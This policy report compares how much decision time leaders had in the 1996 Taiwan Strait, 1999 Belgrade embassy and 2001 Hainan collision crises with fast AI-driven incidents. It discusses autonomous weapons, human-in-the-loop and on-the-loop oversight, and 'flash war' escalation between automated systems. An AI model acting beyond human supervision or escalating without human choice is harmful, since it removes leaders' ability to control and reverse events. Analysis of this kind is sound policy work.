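# Decision time in US–China crises: 1996, 1999 and 2001 compared with AI incidents that unfold in hours

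## What decision time is and why AI might shorten it

Decision time is the time leaders have after learning of an incident before further events close off their choices. In confrontations between the United States and China it has sometimes run to many days, even when the incident itself ended almost at once. At 9:07 on the morning of 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter jet collided about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter crashed into the sea and its pilot died. The American plane recovered from a nearly inverted dive, according to ADST's diplomatic oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), and landed at a Chinese naval airfield on Hainan 26 minutes after the collision. China made its first public statement about 13 hours later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S.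 Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001), and held the 24 crew members for 11 days. The standoff ended with a letter in which Washington said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's presumed death but, as PBS (2001) reported, accepted no blame.

Fast incidents are therefore not new, but the 2001 collision did not set off further collisions. A cyberattack that uses AI to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks could keep spreading, and autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a person choosing each one, could keep firing. Either could continue to act and react for hours before the two governments speak.

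The US and Chinese governments are both using AI and cyber tools to speed up their strategic decisions, according to *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a Quincy Institute manual for American officials by the China specialist Michael Swaine. In the autumn of 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later a memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication line for AI incidents.

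### Crises and their clocks

Swaine's manual defines a political-military crisis as a situation in which leaders perceive a threat to basic interests, time pressure to respond, and a heightened chance of military conflict or of major political and economic damage. The *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, a dataset that scholars of war use widely, has nearly the same three conditions. Johnston (2016), in the *Naval War College Review*, found that Chinese specialists generally describe crises much as Americans do, partly because their literature draws on the American one.

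Perception matters in these definitions. Two automated systems could trade blows for some time before anyone in either capital perceived a crisis at all.

The idea of decision time goes back to the political scientist Charles Hermann. His *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969) defines a crisis as a situation that threatens important goals, surprises decision-makers, and limits the time they have to respond before they face a different decision. By this definition, decision time ends when the situation changes rather than at a fixed hour.

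In one of Hermann's examples, President Truman first met his advisers about the North Korean invasion of the South on a Sunday evening in June 1950, and he committed American ground troops early that Friday. His time was limited by the collapse of the South Korean army, because once the invaders held the whole peninsula, there would be nothing left to defend. In another example, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy took about a week to order a naval blockade. His time was limited by the work on the Soviet missile sites, because removing missiles that were ready to fire would carry a risk that someone launched them. Hermann also saw some evidence that the Korean decision seemed even more rushed to the people making it than the calendar suggests.

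The length of an incident therefore does not determine decision time. Leaders may have weeks to respond to something that took two seconds, provided that nothing important gets worse in the meantime. They may also have almost no time during a confrontation that lasts for months, if one development would take away their best option that night.

Hermann expected that when decision time was short, a small group at the top would take over and skip the usual procedures. With little chance to gather new information, its members would rely on loose historical analogies and on what they already believed about the other side's hostility. He thought such decisions would tend towards under- or over-reaction. He illustrated these hypotheses with Cold War cases but did not test them in that essay. They still describe a recognisable danger for two governments that already distrust each other.

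Hermann also described a faster kind of decision, which he called "reflexive". Leaders who expect a dangerous event prepare a plan, then carry it out with small changes when the event comes. In April 1948 the American general Lucius Clay proposed an airlift in case the Soviet Union cut off ground access to Berlin. When Soviet forces stopped the traffic on 24 June, he called for flights to begin the next day. Automated defence goes further, because people choose the response when they write and approve the software's rules, perhaps years beforehand, and no one has to choose anything on the day.

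### Five stages

*Crisis Management* (2014) explains that researchers often divide a crisis into "occasions for decision", the separate moments at which those in authority must choose. To compare how long things take, this report instead divides a crisis into five stages, based on what the governments are doing. All five also occur in smaller emergencies, such as a burst pipe in a block of flats.

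| Stage | Between two governments | In the block of flats |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Ships, aircraft, weapons or software do damage | A pipe bursts in the upstairs flat |
| Fact-finding | Each side works out what happened and who caused it | The family downstairs looks for the source of the water |
| Internal decision | Each leadership chooses its position and its response | Each household agrees on what to demand or admit |
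| First contact | The two governments have their first substantive exchange | The neighbours speak |
| Settlement | They agree on terms that end the confrontation | They agree on who pays |

First contact means an actual exchange, so unanswered calls and other failed attempts do not count. This matters because in 2001 American officials tried early to reach senior Chinese counterparts, but *Eleven Days Part II*, The Wire China's oral history for the 25th anniversary, describes them struggling to communicate.

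The stages can overlap. Governments may talk while still collecting facts, and they may settle without agreeing on them, as they did in 2001. Leader-mediated de-escalation is the process in which national leaders make or approve the choices that end a confrontation and communicate them through diplomats, envoys, letters or calls. It takes up most of the lower part of the table and depends on people who sleep, travel, consult and argue.

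The water, meanwhile, is still running. Whether the neighbours can afford a long argument depends on whether somebody has found the stopcock.

### Speed and human control

Machine speed is a pace set by software that is too fast for a person to approve each step. In the United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, Tshilidzi Marwala writes that algorithms now take seconds or milliseconds to make decisions that once took hours of human deliberation. He gives no timed military case, so this is a general description rather than a measurement. He also writes that a system that sends its data to a distant computing centre is easier to audit, but that even a three-second delay could be critical against a cyberattack or a hypersonic missile. Avoiding that delay is a reason to put the AI on the drone or ship itself, where it is harder for supervisors to monitor.

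How much a person can slow things down depends on that person's role. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the categories in the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons:

- With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. The weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it.
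- With a human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further intervention.

US policy prohibits none of these. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term. The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so its categories describe a cyber incident only by analogy. The categories may also change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

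Whether a human is in the loop or on it makes a large difference to decision time. When a person in the loop must approve each action, each approval gives the capital a chance to order them to hold fire. A supervisor on the loop has to notice a problem, judge it and intervene before the system's next move. If the exchange takes less time than that, the supervisor has little practical power to stop it. A broken radio link has the same effect, and militaries want autonomy partly because they expect to lose their links.

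Some defenders of autonomous weapons object to the language of loops. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that it wrongly suggests continuous oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack, and that the judgement that counts is the one a person makes before deploying the weapon. That seems fair as a point about responsibility, but it also means that the last human decision may come before the crisis starts. Hegseth has told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones, but legal experts told CNN that the speed of AI-assisted targeting raises new questions about when, and how often, a person needs to be involved.

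### How a crisis could grow without anyone choosing it

Inadvertent escalation is a rise in conflict that neither side's leaders intended. Marwala describes how software might cause it. In his hypothetical example, one country's system estimates a 70 per cent likelihood of attack and triggers a defensive posture. The other country's system detects the new posture, classifies it as preparation for an attack and triggers a response, which appears to confirm the first estimate. He calls the possible result a "flash war". The example assumes that both governments have connected forecasts directly to military moves.

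A less extreme version does not need this assumption. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes escalation that emerges from interactions among automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond. People still make choices in this version, but they make them late and with poor information. Once a confrontation has started, it can also continue for ordinary reasons. *Back to the Brink*, from the Dutch research centre HCSS, points out that not losing becomes a goal in its own right, even where the original stakes were low.

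To stop a crisis from escalating, leaders need to know who caused the incident and whether it was ordered, unauthorised or accidental. Establishing this is called attribution. In 2001 everyone knew at once whose aircraft had collided, but the governments still disagreed about the cause. Beijing said that the American plane had suddenly turned, while the American commander in the Pacific said that the fighter had bumped into its wing. Even a government's own leaders may not know what its forces intended. Swaine warns in his manual that local Chinese military units sometimes act without authority. He writes that before Chinese leaders contact Washington, they are likely to consider questions including "who is to blame?" and whether the event was plausibly an accident. Autonomous software adds an awkward case, in which commanders authorised the system but nobody ordered what it did.

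Writers on strategy now commonly worry that AI will cut decision time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race to build advanced AI would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) look at proxy wars, in which great powers back opposing sides. No Cold War proxy war grew into a direct great-power war, which they attribute partly to communication between the rivals and to decision timelines that were hours long. If AI shortens those timelines, it will remove one of these protections against escalation.

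These arguments are mostly about the direction of change. Kempkey and colleagues state that they judge whether a risk rises or falls, not by how much. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier studies of AI and nuclear strategy, which had to theorise about how AI systems would reason without data on what those systems choose.

AI might also lengthen decision time, which starts when leaders learn of an incident. Swaine's manual allows that AI can process more information, reduce human error and give faster warning, and an earlier warning can give leaders more time to decide. But a government might give up decision time on purpose. *AI Arms and Influence* cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more believable because they reduce human control.

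### The question in three parts

Asking whether AI makes crises "too fast" for diplomacy runs together things that can vary separately. The useful question has three parts.

1. Does the incident end before leaders engage?
2. Does harm continue while they deliberate?
3. Can they still reverse what has been done?

For the 2001 collision, the answer to the first question is clearly yes. The answer to the second is mixed. The feared shooting war did not begin, but the crew remained in detention and the Chinese military had a damaged American intelligence plane to examine, so some harm continued, though slowly enough for diplomats to manage. On the third, China could send the crew home and return the aircraft, but nobody could bring back the pilot. An AI incident might produce any combination of answers, and a very fast one that stops by itself could leave leaders with more time than a slower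 one that does not.

This report compares AI incidents that unfold in hours with three US–China crises. In 1995 and 1996, after President Clinton let Taiwan's president visit the United States, China held military exercises and fired missiles near Taiwan, and Washington sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington said the bombing was a mistake. The third crisis was the Hainan collision of April 2001.

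*Managing Sino-American Crises* (Swaine, Zhang and Cohen, 2006) includes case studies of the Taiwan Strait and the embassy bombing, so American and Chinese scholars have already studied much of this history. The three crises from 1996 to 2001 are a somewhat favourable sample, though, because they all ended without fighting between the two countries. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* counts nine major US–China crises since 1949, including the Korean War. The three also predate the Defense Telephone Link, a direct line between the two defence establishments set up under a 2008 agreement.

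## How the days were spent in 1996, 1999 and 2001

After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, the US ambassador apologised to China's Foreign Ministry within hours, but the two presidents did not speak for almost a week. After the Hainan collision in April 2001, the next US ambassador spent most of a Sunday trying to find anyone in Beijing who would talk to him. Both crises began with an accident that surprised leaders on both sides. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of March 1996, by contrast, China chose the dates, and nearly everything the two militaries did that month was a planned signal.

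### March 1996: signals on a known calendar

By March 1996, the quarrel over the American visa for Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, was ten months old. *Averting Escalation and Avoiding War* (Gunness and Saunders, 2022), a US National Defense University study that draws on 29 interviews, divides China's response into three phases. In the first, Chinese forces fired six ballistic missiles near Taiwan in July 1995 and held live-fire exercises in August. In the second, they held more exercises in October and November, before Taiwan's legislative elections. The third led up to the island's first democratic presidential election, on 23 March 1996. Gunness and Saunders suggest that without the third phase, people might remember the crisis as having ended in October 1995, when Clinton met Jiang Zemin.

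There was plenty of warning before the third phase. *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* (Ross 2000) reports that China massed more than 100,000 troops in Fujian province from late January through February. American officials said they did not expect an attack, and in early February they told a visiting vice foreign minister that China should not try to intimidate Taiwan. The United States had sent an unplanned signal on 19 December, when the carrier *Nimitz* sailed through the Taiwan Strait to avoid bad weather. American officials believed that China's leaders had not noticed, and Taiwan revealed the passage to the media more than a month later.

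Wu (2008) writes in *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States* that Beijing announced the date, location and nature of each exercise in advance. Its forces then fired short-range missiles into areas off the Taiwanese ports of Keelung and Kaohsiung. On 8 March Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, spent a day in talks with Liu Huaqiu, a visiting Chinese deputy foreign minister. American officials warned Liu about the missile firings during the visit, but Wu's account of the talks focuses on reassurance. Lake described American policy towards China as a whole, including plans to improve relations, hoping that Beijing would look beyond the current dispute. Wu relies on later comments by the Chinese ambassador, who attended the talks, so they may have been less friendly than this account suggests.

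Clinton then sent the two aircraft carrier groups. Wu places the decision after the talks with Liu, and one of the carriers, the *Independence*, was launching fighters east of Taiwan on 10 March, which suggests that Washington took about two days at most. Officials disagreed about the route. The defence secretary, William Perry, proposed sending the ships through the Taiwan Strait itself. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the admiral in charge of the Pacific, Joseph Prueher, thought this needlessly provocative, and they prevailed. (Prueher was the ambassador who could not get through to anyone in 2001.)

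Each government also told the other what limits it would observe. According to a senior Chinese officer whom Wu interviewed, Washington assured Beijing that the carriers would not enter the strait. Beijing privately told Washington that its exercises would stay around Pingtan, a Chinese island off the Fujian coast, amid rumours that China would seize one of the small islands that Taiwan holds. American officials also pressed Taiwan, which postponed a live-fire exercise of its own. The exercises, the carrier deployments and the warnings all led up to the election, whose date everyone knew and which Gunness and Saunders treat as the end of the crisis.

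Several of the five stages therefore hardly appear in 1996. Officials had little fact-finding to do, because China had published its plans and American intelligence agencies agreed that they were watching a show of force. Gunness and Saunders add that China's limited military capabilities made this consensus easier to reach. The two governments never stopped talking, so they did not need to establish first contact. They also negotiated no terms at the end. The case is weak evidence of how long leaders need after a surprise.

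Despite the planning, the month was dangerous and disruptive. Wu thinks that if the carriers had entered the strait, China would very likely have escalated, for example with more missiles or submarine manoeuvres against the ships. The Heritage Foundation's *China's Missile Diplomacy* described a "virtual blockade" near Taiwan's two main ports that forced international ships and aircraft to go around.

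### May 1999: an apology in hours, a phone call in six days

The bombs fell at 5:45 a.m. Beijing time on Saturday 8 May, when it was still 7 May in Europe. They killed three journalists and injured more than 20 embassy staff. Accounts differ on the number of bombs. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) gives five, while Paul Godwin's chapter in Scobell and Wortzel's *Chinese National Security Decisionmaking Under Stress* (2005) gives three.

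China's Politburo, the top leadership of the Communist Party, met that morning. According to Godwin, it decided to condemn the bombing, ask for a special meeting of the UN Security Council and send an aircraft for the embassy's staff. It also decided to guide the protests it expected at American missions, with enough police to keep order. Ambassador James Sasser contacted the Foreign Ministry during the morning to apologise. In the afternoon a deputy foreign minister summoned him to receive a formal protest, and crowds began to gather outside his embassy.

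It was night in Washington for much of this time. Clinton later told reporters in Oklahoma that the bombing was a "tragic mistake", but insisted that the air war against Yugoslavia must continue. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright made the same two points in a letter she carried to the Chinese embassy in Washington that evening.

The crowds in Beijing grew harder to control after dark. People threw rocks, paint bombs and a few Molotov cocktails over the embassy walls, and early on Sunday the staff began destroying sensitive documents in case the protesters broke in. In Chengdu, protesters burned the American consul general's residence. China's leaders met again on Sunday afternoon. They sent more police, put Vice President Hu Jintao on television to call for calm, and decided to suspend several kinds of talks with Washington. Clinton wrote to Jiang that day and tried to phone him, but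 the Chinese side would not arrange the call.

On Monday 10 May the police began to admit only groups with written permission. Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan gave Sasser four demands: an official apology, a full investigation, prompt publication of the results, and severe punishment for those responsible. The same day Clinton said publicly at a White House event on youth violence, "I apologize, I regret this." When asked about the telephone call, his spokesman told a White House briefing that the next step was up to Jiang. Chinese media began to report the American apologies on Tuesday, and by Wednesday the demonstrations were over. On Thursday Clinton signed a book of condolence in front of the Chinese ambassador.

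Jiang took the call on the night of Friday 14 May. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), he tells Clinton that he has received his letter, heard about the meeting with the ambassador, and noticed that Clinton has apologised again. Jiang could now present the call as a response to what Washington had already done in public.

Each side blamed the other for the six days. An American official told a congressional subcommittee on 27 May that Jiang's delay in taking the call was "inexplicable" and that state media had held back the apologies for several crucial days (USC US-China Institute, *The Effects on US-China Relations of the Accidental Bombing*, 1999). Wu thinks the Americans were largely responsible for the slowness. He argues that China might have reacted very differently if Clinton had promptly apologised, promised to investigate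 and punish, and offered compensation. Both complaints seem partly right. Sasser was quick, but he was only an ambassador, and the president's first words fell short of an apology. Clinton did apologise in Sunday's letter, but the Chinese public did not hear about it until Tuesday. Wu admits that the reason for this is unclear, though he suspects that Beijing found the early apologies inadequate.

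The call lowered the tension but didn't settle anything. Thomas Pickering, the under secretary of state who was to explain the bombing, was ready to travel in late May or early June, but Beijing postponed his visit, saying public feeling was still too strong. He delivered his report on 16 June according to the Foreign Ministry, or 17 June according to Godwin. He said American planners had been aiming at a Yugoslav military supply office and had guessed its position from the numbering of nearby streets. The databases that should have caught the mistake, he said, still showed the Chinese embassy at its old address. China rejected the explanation, but on 30 July the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured, and on 16 December it agreed to pay $28 million for the building. China promised $2.87 million for the damage to American missions.

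### April 2001: twelve hours to a first meeting

The collision happened just after nine in the morning on 1 April. Prueher, who had retired from the navy and was now ambassador in Beijing, was at a Sunday service when the embassy called. He told The Wire China (2026) that the Foreign Ministry was not accepting calls. Darryl Johnson, a senior State Department official, told ADST that most of China's senior leaders were out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. Johnson got a call at about nine on Saturday evening in Washington, roughly an hour after the collision. By midnight there, CNN was running the story every half-hour, and Chinese and American officials had not yet met.

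A wait of about twelve hours fits the evidence best, though participants remember it differently. Prueher recalls an urgent summons from the ministry at about nine that night, twelve hours after the collision. Wu and Godwin also give about twelve hours, and officials at the time told the Los Angeles Times, in *Talks Nearly Out of Control in Early Hours*, that it was almost half a day. Johnson puts the meeting at seven. Jim Moriarty, the embassy's political counsellor, told The Wire China 25 years later that Beijing took three days to respond. By Johnson's account Moriarty was at the Sunday meeting, so he may have meant a proper answer rather than a first conversation.

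At the meeting, Assistant Foreign Minister Zhou Wenzhong accused the American crew of invading China's airspace, ramming its fighter and landing without permission, and he demanded an apology and reparations. Prueher disagreed with every point, but he learned from Zhou that the crew were safe.

Both governments had gone public by the next morning, though it is unclear which did so first. Wu criticises the US Pacific Command for issuing a statement that made quiet diplomacy impossible. The Congressional Research Service, however, places China's announcement about five hours before the American commander's press conference. Johnson remembers a short American statement that went out before Beijing had replied.

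Zhou met Prueher again about a day after their first meeting, asked more clearly for an apology, and said that American officials could see the crew the following evening. Around midnight Beijing time, President George W. Bush said in Washington that he was "troubled" by the lack of a timely response. The Pentagon had meanwhile ordered three homebound destroyers to move closer to Hainan. An American general, Neal Sealock, met the crew around midnight on 3 April, some 63 hours after the collision.

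Prueher says he and Zhou "wasted" their first two days arguing about whose fault the collision was. As a former navy pilot, he knew a slow propeller plane could hardly have rammed a fighter, and he said so at length. Then Kenneth Lieberthal, a China scholar who had worked in the Clinton White House and happened to be in Beijing, told him the Chinese would never admit fault. Prueher asked Secretary of State Colin Powell for permission to drop the subject, and Powell agreed.

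After that the talks moved quickly for a while. On 4 April Powell wrote to Vice Premier Qian Qichen proposing a way out, and said publicly that he regretted the loss of the pilot. Jiang repeated his demand for an apology and left, as planned, for a tour of Latin America. On 5 April Prueher and Zhou agreed on five steps. China would publish Powell's words of regret, and the United States would then make an official statement. After that, China would release the crew, the two sides would meet to discuss how to prevent further accidents, and China would return the aircraft.

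#### The letter

The official statement became a letter from Prueher to Tang, and drafting began on 6 April. Prueher and Zhou usually met twice a day. China wanted an apology for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing. The Americans would not apologise for anything connected with the collision, so the two men looked for an English phrase that China could call an apology even though the United States could deny it was one.

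Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the necessary language was in place by Friday 6 April and underwent only minor "fiddling" afterwards. They said it took five more days to convince Beijing that it would get nothing better. Wu's account does not quite match. He describes the wording moving from "regret" to "sorry" to "very sorry" between 6 and 9 April, and Powell was still testing the word "sorry" on television on the 8th. The officials also had a reason to play down late concessions. They may well have regarded an added "very" as fiddling, but Tang writes in his memoirs that he had experts study the English, and that they concluded that "sorry" did express an apology between governments and that "very" strengthened it.

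I think the outline of the deal existed by 6 April and its most important wording followed within three days. Even by Wu's dates, the text was largely ready about two days before Beijing accepted it on 11 April.

Johnson blames Jiang's trip for the lull. He says the process "virtually stopped" when Jiang left and picked up on 9 April, when he thinks Jiang returned. But Jiang was not due back until 17 April, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Suarez, reporting for PBS on 11 April, said he was still touring South America. His return therefore cannot explain why the process picked up, though his absence may have slowed it.

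The last day, 11 April, nearly went wrong. According to Godwin's account in Scobell and Wortzel, Chinese officials asked for a signed letter before Prueher had met Tang and would not say when the crew could leave. They also produced a "memorandum of transfer" that blamed the United States for the collision and misspelled some of the crew's names. Prueher refused to hand over a signed letter early and said there would be no meeting that day without assurances about the crew's release. The officials gave way, Tang accepted the letter, and Beijing announced the release at about six in the evening. The crew flew out the next morning.

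Getting the plane back took much longer. At talks on 18 April, the Chinese delegation raised the cause of the collision again, and the American leader threatened to walk out. American technicians inspected the plane in early May and thought it could fly again after repairs, but China refused to let it. Prueher says Chinese officials had privately told him they would let it fly out at the end of May, and he blames the Pentagon's "hardball" approach for the change. The Congressional Research Service notes instead that China refused after the United States resumed reconnaissance flights on 7 May. Workers eventually took the plane apart, and its fuselage left Hainan in a Russian cargo aircraft on 3 July. China sent a bill for about $1 million and rejected the Pentagon's offer of $34,567.

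### Time per stage

The times in the table start from the bombing in 1999 and from the collision in 2001. The stages overlapped, so the rows do not add up to a total.

| Stage | Taiwan Strait, March 1996 | Belgrade, 1999 | Hainan, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | A series of exercises, announced in advance | One air strike | 26 minutes from collision to landing |
| Fact-finding | Little to do | 39 days to the American report, which China rejected | About 2 days of argument over fault, without agreement |
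| Internal decision | About 2 days in Washington, over the carriers | Hours in Beijing for the first measures; about a day and a half for the next | About 3 days in Beijing |
| First contact | Talks already under way | Hours for the ambassador; 6½ days for the presidents | About 12 hours for the ambassador; no call between the presidents |
| Settlement | No negotiated terms; the election came 15 days after the talks with Liu | 83 days for the casualties; 222 days for the embassy building | Just over 10 days for the crew; 93 days for the aircraft |

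American participants still complain about China's silence on the first day in 2001, but it made up only about a twentieth of the time before Beijing announced the crew's release. An instant answer from the Foreign Ministry would have calmed people in Washington, but it might not have brought the crew home much sooner, because Beijing had not yet decided what it wanted.

### What the governments did with the time

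Some of the time went on finding out what had happened. Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific in 2001, later learned at a seminar in Beijing that the capital had received five reports from Hainan, all of which differed. The navy, the army commander, the senior party official and the governor had each sent one. China's leaders also wanted to know what the American plane had been doing, and interrogators questioned its crew for hours at a time.

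This work may have corrected a mistaken account of the collision. Moriarty remembers Prueher using his hands to show a room of Chinese officials why China's official version was impossible. The men Moriarty took for soldiers stared straight ahead, while those he took for diplomats looked shocked, and he concluded that the military had deceived the diplomats. Facial expressions are weak evidence, but Wu also notes that China stopped pressing its version once negotiations began, and questions whether the military had given accurate information.

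The governments never agreed on the facts of the 1999 or 2001 accident. In 1999 China waited more than five weeks for a detailed American explanation and rejected it outright, but the two sides still reached a deal on compensation. Leaders needed only enough information to choose a course of action, which is much less than they would have needed to agree on the cause.

They also had to agree on a position at home. According to Wu, China's leaders concluded early in the 2001 crisis that the collision was an accident and that they should resolve it soon, but they had no clear plan until the third day: an apology in exchange for the crew, then the aircraft, then the reconnaissance flights. In Washington, Bush at first expected China to release the crew within a day, and did nothing. The White House did not put the State Department in charge and have the destroyers withdrawn until 3 April.

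Calming the public took up much of the first week in both accidents. Over about five days in 1999, China's leaders let people protest, then tried to limit the damage, then wound the protests down. In 2001 they prevented large protests from starting. Dennis Wilder, who ran China analysis at the CIA, saw censors immediately remove online calls to attack American missions. He told the White House that Beijing needed a period of public mourning for the pilot, probably about a week. Staff kept calling him to ask whether he was sure. The crew went home before the 14-day search for the pilot ended.

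The two governments spent the remaining days negotiating the wording of the letter, including the word "very". That word allowed Jiang to tell his public that the Americans had apologised and Bush to tell his that they had not. Powell helped by keeping the letter at ambassador level. By Prueher's account, Powell joked that they could say it came from "that stupid ambassador" and not from the president or himself.

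### Useful delay and obstruction

A delay was useful if, by the end of it, a government knew something new or could accept something it could not accept before. By that standard, the time spent sorting out the five reports from Hainan was useful, as were the wait for the crowds to go home in 1999 and most of the work on the letter.

Other delays in 2001 were avoidable. As Wu points out, the Foreign Ministry could have answered the telephone on the first day to say that the crew were alive and that an official position would follow. He also thinks that China should have released the crew early and kept only the plane while it negotiated, since it never meant to hold the crew hostage. Beijing's new demands on the morning of 11 April gained it nothing and put the agreement at risk. On the American side, two days of argument about fault achieved little, and the destroyers and Bush's public warning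 made Beijing's position harder.

The postponement of Pickering's visit is harder to classify. Public anger in China was real, but Godwin argues that Jiang deliberately prolonged the whole process in 1999 because the United States wanted a quick end and he could look tough by making it wait. On this view, the delay obstructed Washington but protected Jiang at home from critics who called him soft on America, while Chinese officials signalled that they did not want a confrontation.

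### Why it was safe to wait

The events that set off the 2001 crisis were over within half an hour. The damaged plane sat on a runway and its crew were under guard, so neither could cause a new incident. American reconnaissance flights off the coast stopped until 7 May, according to the Congressional Research Service, though Blair remembers the pause lasting a couple of months. The White House also rejected a proposal to send an aircraft carrier group to the area.

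The 2001 crisis might have gone differently in its first few minutes. The American pilot, Shane Osborn, says that the second Chinese fighter moved behind his crippled plane, and that its pilot asked for permission to shoot it down but someone on the ground refused. The story rests on Osborn's word, but if it is true, the eleven days of diplomacy depended on that one refusal over the radio. Osborn also thinks that if the crew had died, Americans might have concluded that China had shot them down, because no survivors could have said that it was an accident.

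The situation was less static in 1999. NATO kept bombing Yugoslavia throughout, and American leaders said so while apologizing. But no more bombs hit Chinese diplomats, and the most urgent danger was now in Beijing, where a crowd could have broken into the US embassy and killed Americans. China's leaders had underestimated the protests, but they controlled the police and the buses that brought the students, and they regained control within days. No American in China was killed or seriously injured.

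In 1996 US and Chinese forces moved for weeks, and safety depended on keeping them apart. The US carriers stayed out of the strait, China kept its exercises where it had said they would be, and the disruption to shipping had an end date.

The harm was also limited and easy to see in all three cases. Both governments knew who had died in Belgrade and off Hainan and where the missiles had landed. They argued for months about causes and compensation, but neither had to wonder whether there was more damage to find.

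## Why Beijing answers slowly, and whether it still would

Ambassador Prueher waited twelve hours for a meeting in April 2001, which was close to normal. Drew Holliday, an adviser in the defence attaché's office at the US embassy in Beijing, estimates that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), typically stop communicating with the other country for 12 to 24 hours after an unplanned military incident. In the same chapter of *China’s Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict* (Holliday, Logan and colleagues, 2023), he points out that this is when American officials most want information and can get the least.

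### What happens before anyone replies

Holliday bases his account on past crises and on conversations with Chinese officers and researchers. Swaine's manual for the Quincy Institute, which is current to August 2026, draws on more than 15 years of simulations and discussions with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. Swaine admits that outsiders understand the process poorly. He and Holliday disagree about who takes charge but largely agree on the order of the steps.

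A report from the front line first has to reach Beijing. Swaine thinks it probably goes through one of the PLA's five theatre commands (regional headquarters) to the military office that deals with foreign armed forces. That office probably reports to the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. The senior civilian who heads the commission's office would probably decide whether to tell Xi. One well-informed Chinese contact thought Xi would get involved only if someone had died or shots had been fired. If that is right, it might be some time before he dealt with a cyberattack that killed nobody.

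In Holliday's account, the PLA's own reports go up through its Joint Staff Department to the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces, which Xi also heads. Messages from the American embassy to the PLA go up separately, through the defence minister. The commission takes over the decisions as soon as the news reaches it. A retired Chinese officer told Holliday that the chain of command then has "only two nodes", the national leadership and the commander on the scene. American commanders and ambassadors keep much of their authority for longer. An American admiral who calls his Chinese counterpart in the first hours may therefore reach someone who no longer has the authority to make decisions.

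The Foreign Ministry may accept messages during this time, as it accepted the American ambassador's apology in 1999. But Holliday knows of no way those messages would reach the military commission in the first hours. Swaine gives civilians a larger role, though he too thinks coordination between the PLA and the Foreign Ministry is probably still weak. The two accounts may describe different cases, since Holliday writes only about sudden incidents between the US and Chinese militaries.

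Next, the leaders settle who is to blame and whether the event could have been an accident. According to Swaine, they also ask how close it was to Chinese territory or to a major political date, whether the other side's actions were excessive for the stakes, and whether a third country such as Japan was doing something at the same time. Holliday's list includes whether anyone died, whether one side holds the other's people or property, what the public already knows, and whether the incident was over by the time the leaders heard of it.

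Holliday thinks that Western officials assign blame for a collision by looking for its immediate cause, such as which pilot turned, while Chinese leaders are more likely to ask why an American aircraft was there at all. Better evidence about the last ten seconds of a flight doesn't answer that second question.

The leaders then agree on principles for handling the crisis, which in the past have included showing resolve, taking the moral high ground and avoiding war with the United States. They also decide roughly what outcome they want. They authorise a substantive exchange with the other government only after settling both.

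In 2001 the first of these decisions came quickly and caused trouble later. China's state news agency blamed the American plane on the day of the collision, two days before Beijing had a plan. James Mulvenon, a specialist on the Chinese military, argues in *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis* that this account probably began at the Hainan airbase and passed through several layers of the PLA before any civilian saw it. Civilian leaders could not accuse the military of lying without strong evidence, and they could get that evidence only by questioning the account. Once the state had made the dead pilot a martyr, nobody could retract the account.

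### Why junior officials will not talk

A Chinese duty officer will rarely pick up the telephone just to say that the leadership is still meeting, though an American might expect it. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) explains why. The Chinese system sends information down more readily than up, and people below the top have little authority to decide anything. An official who dealt directly with a foreign government could also be accused of being under foreign influence. So nobody wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days.

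Senior PLA officers can speak to foreign militaries in a crisis only after Party leaders have approved their talking points, according to Pacific Forum (2022), so another hotline is unlikely to speed them up. David Sedney, who negotiated the Defense Telephone Link for the Pentagon, found that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked Americans for holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, and then nothing happened (Associated Press, *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*, in Fortune, 2023).

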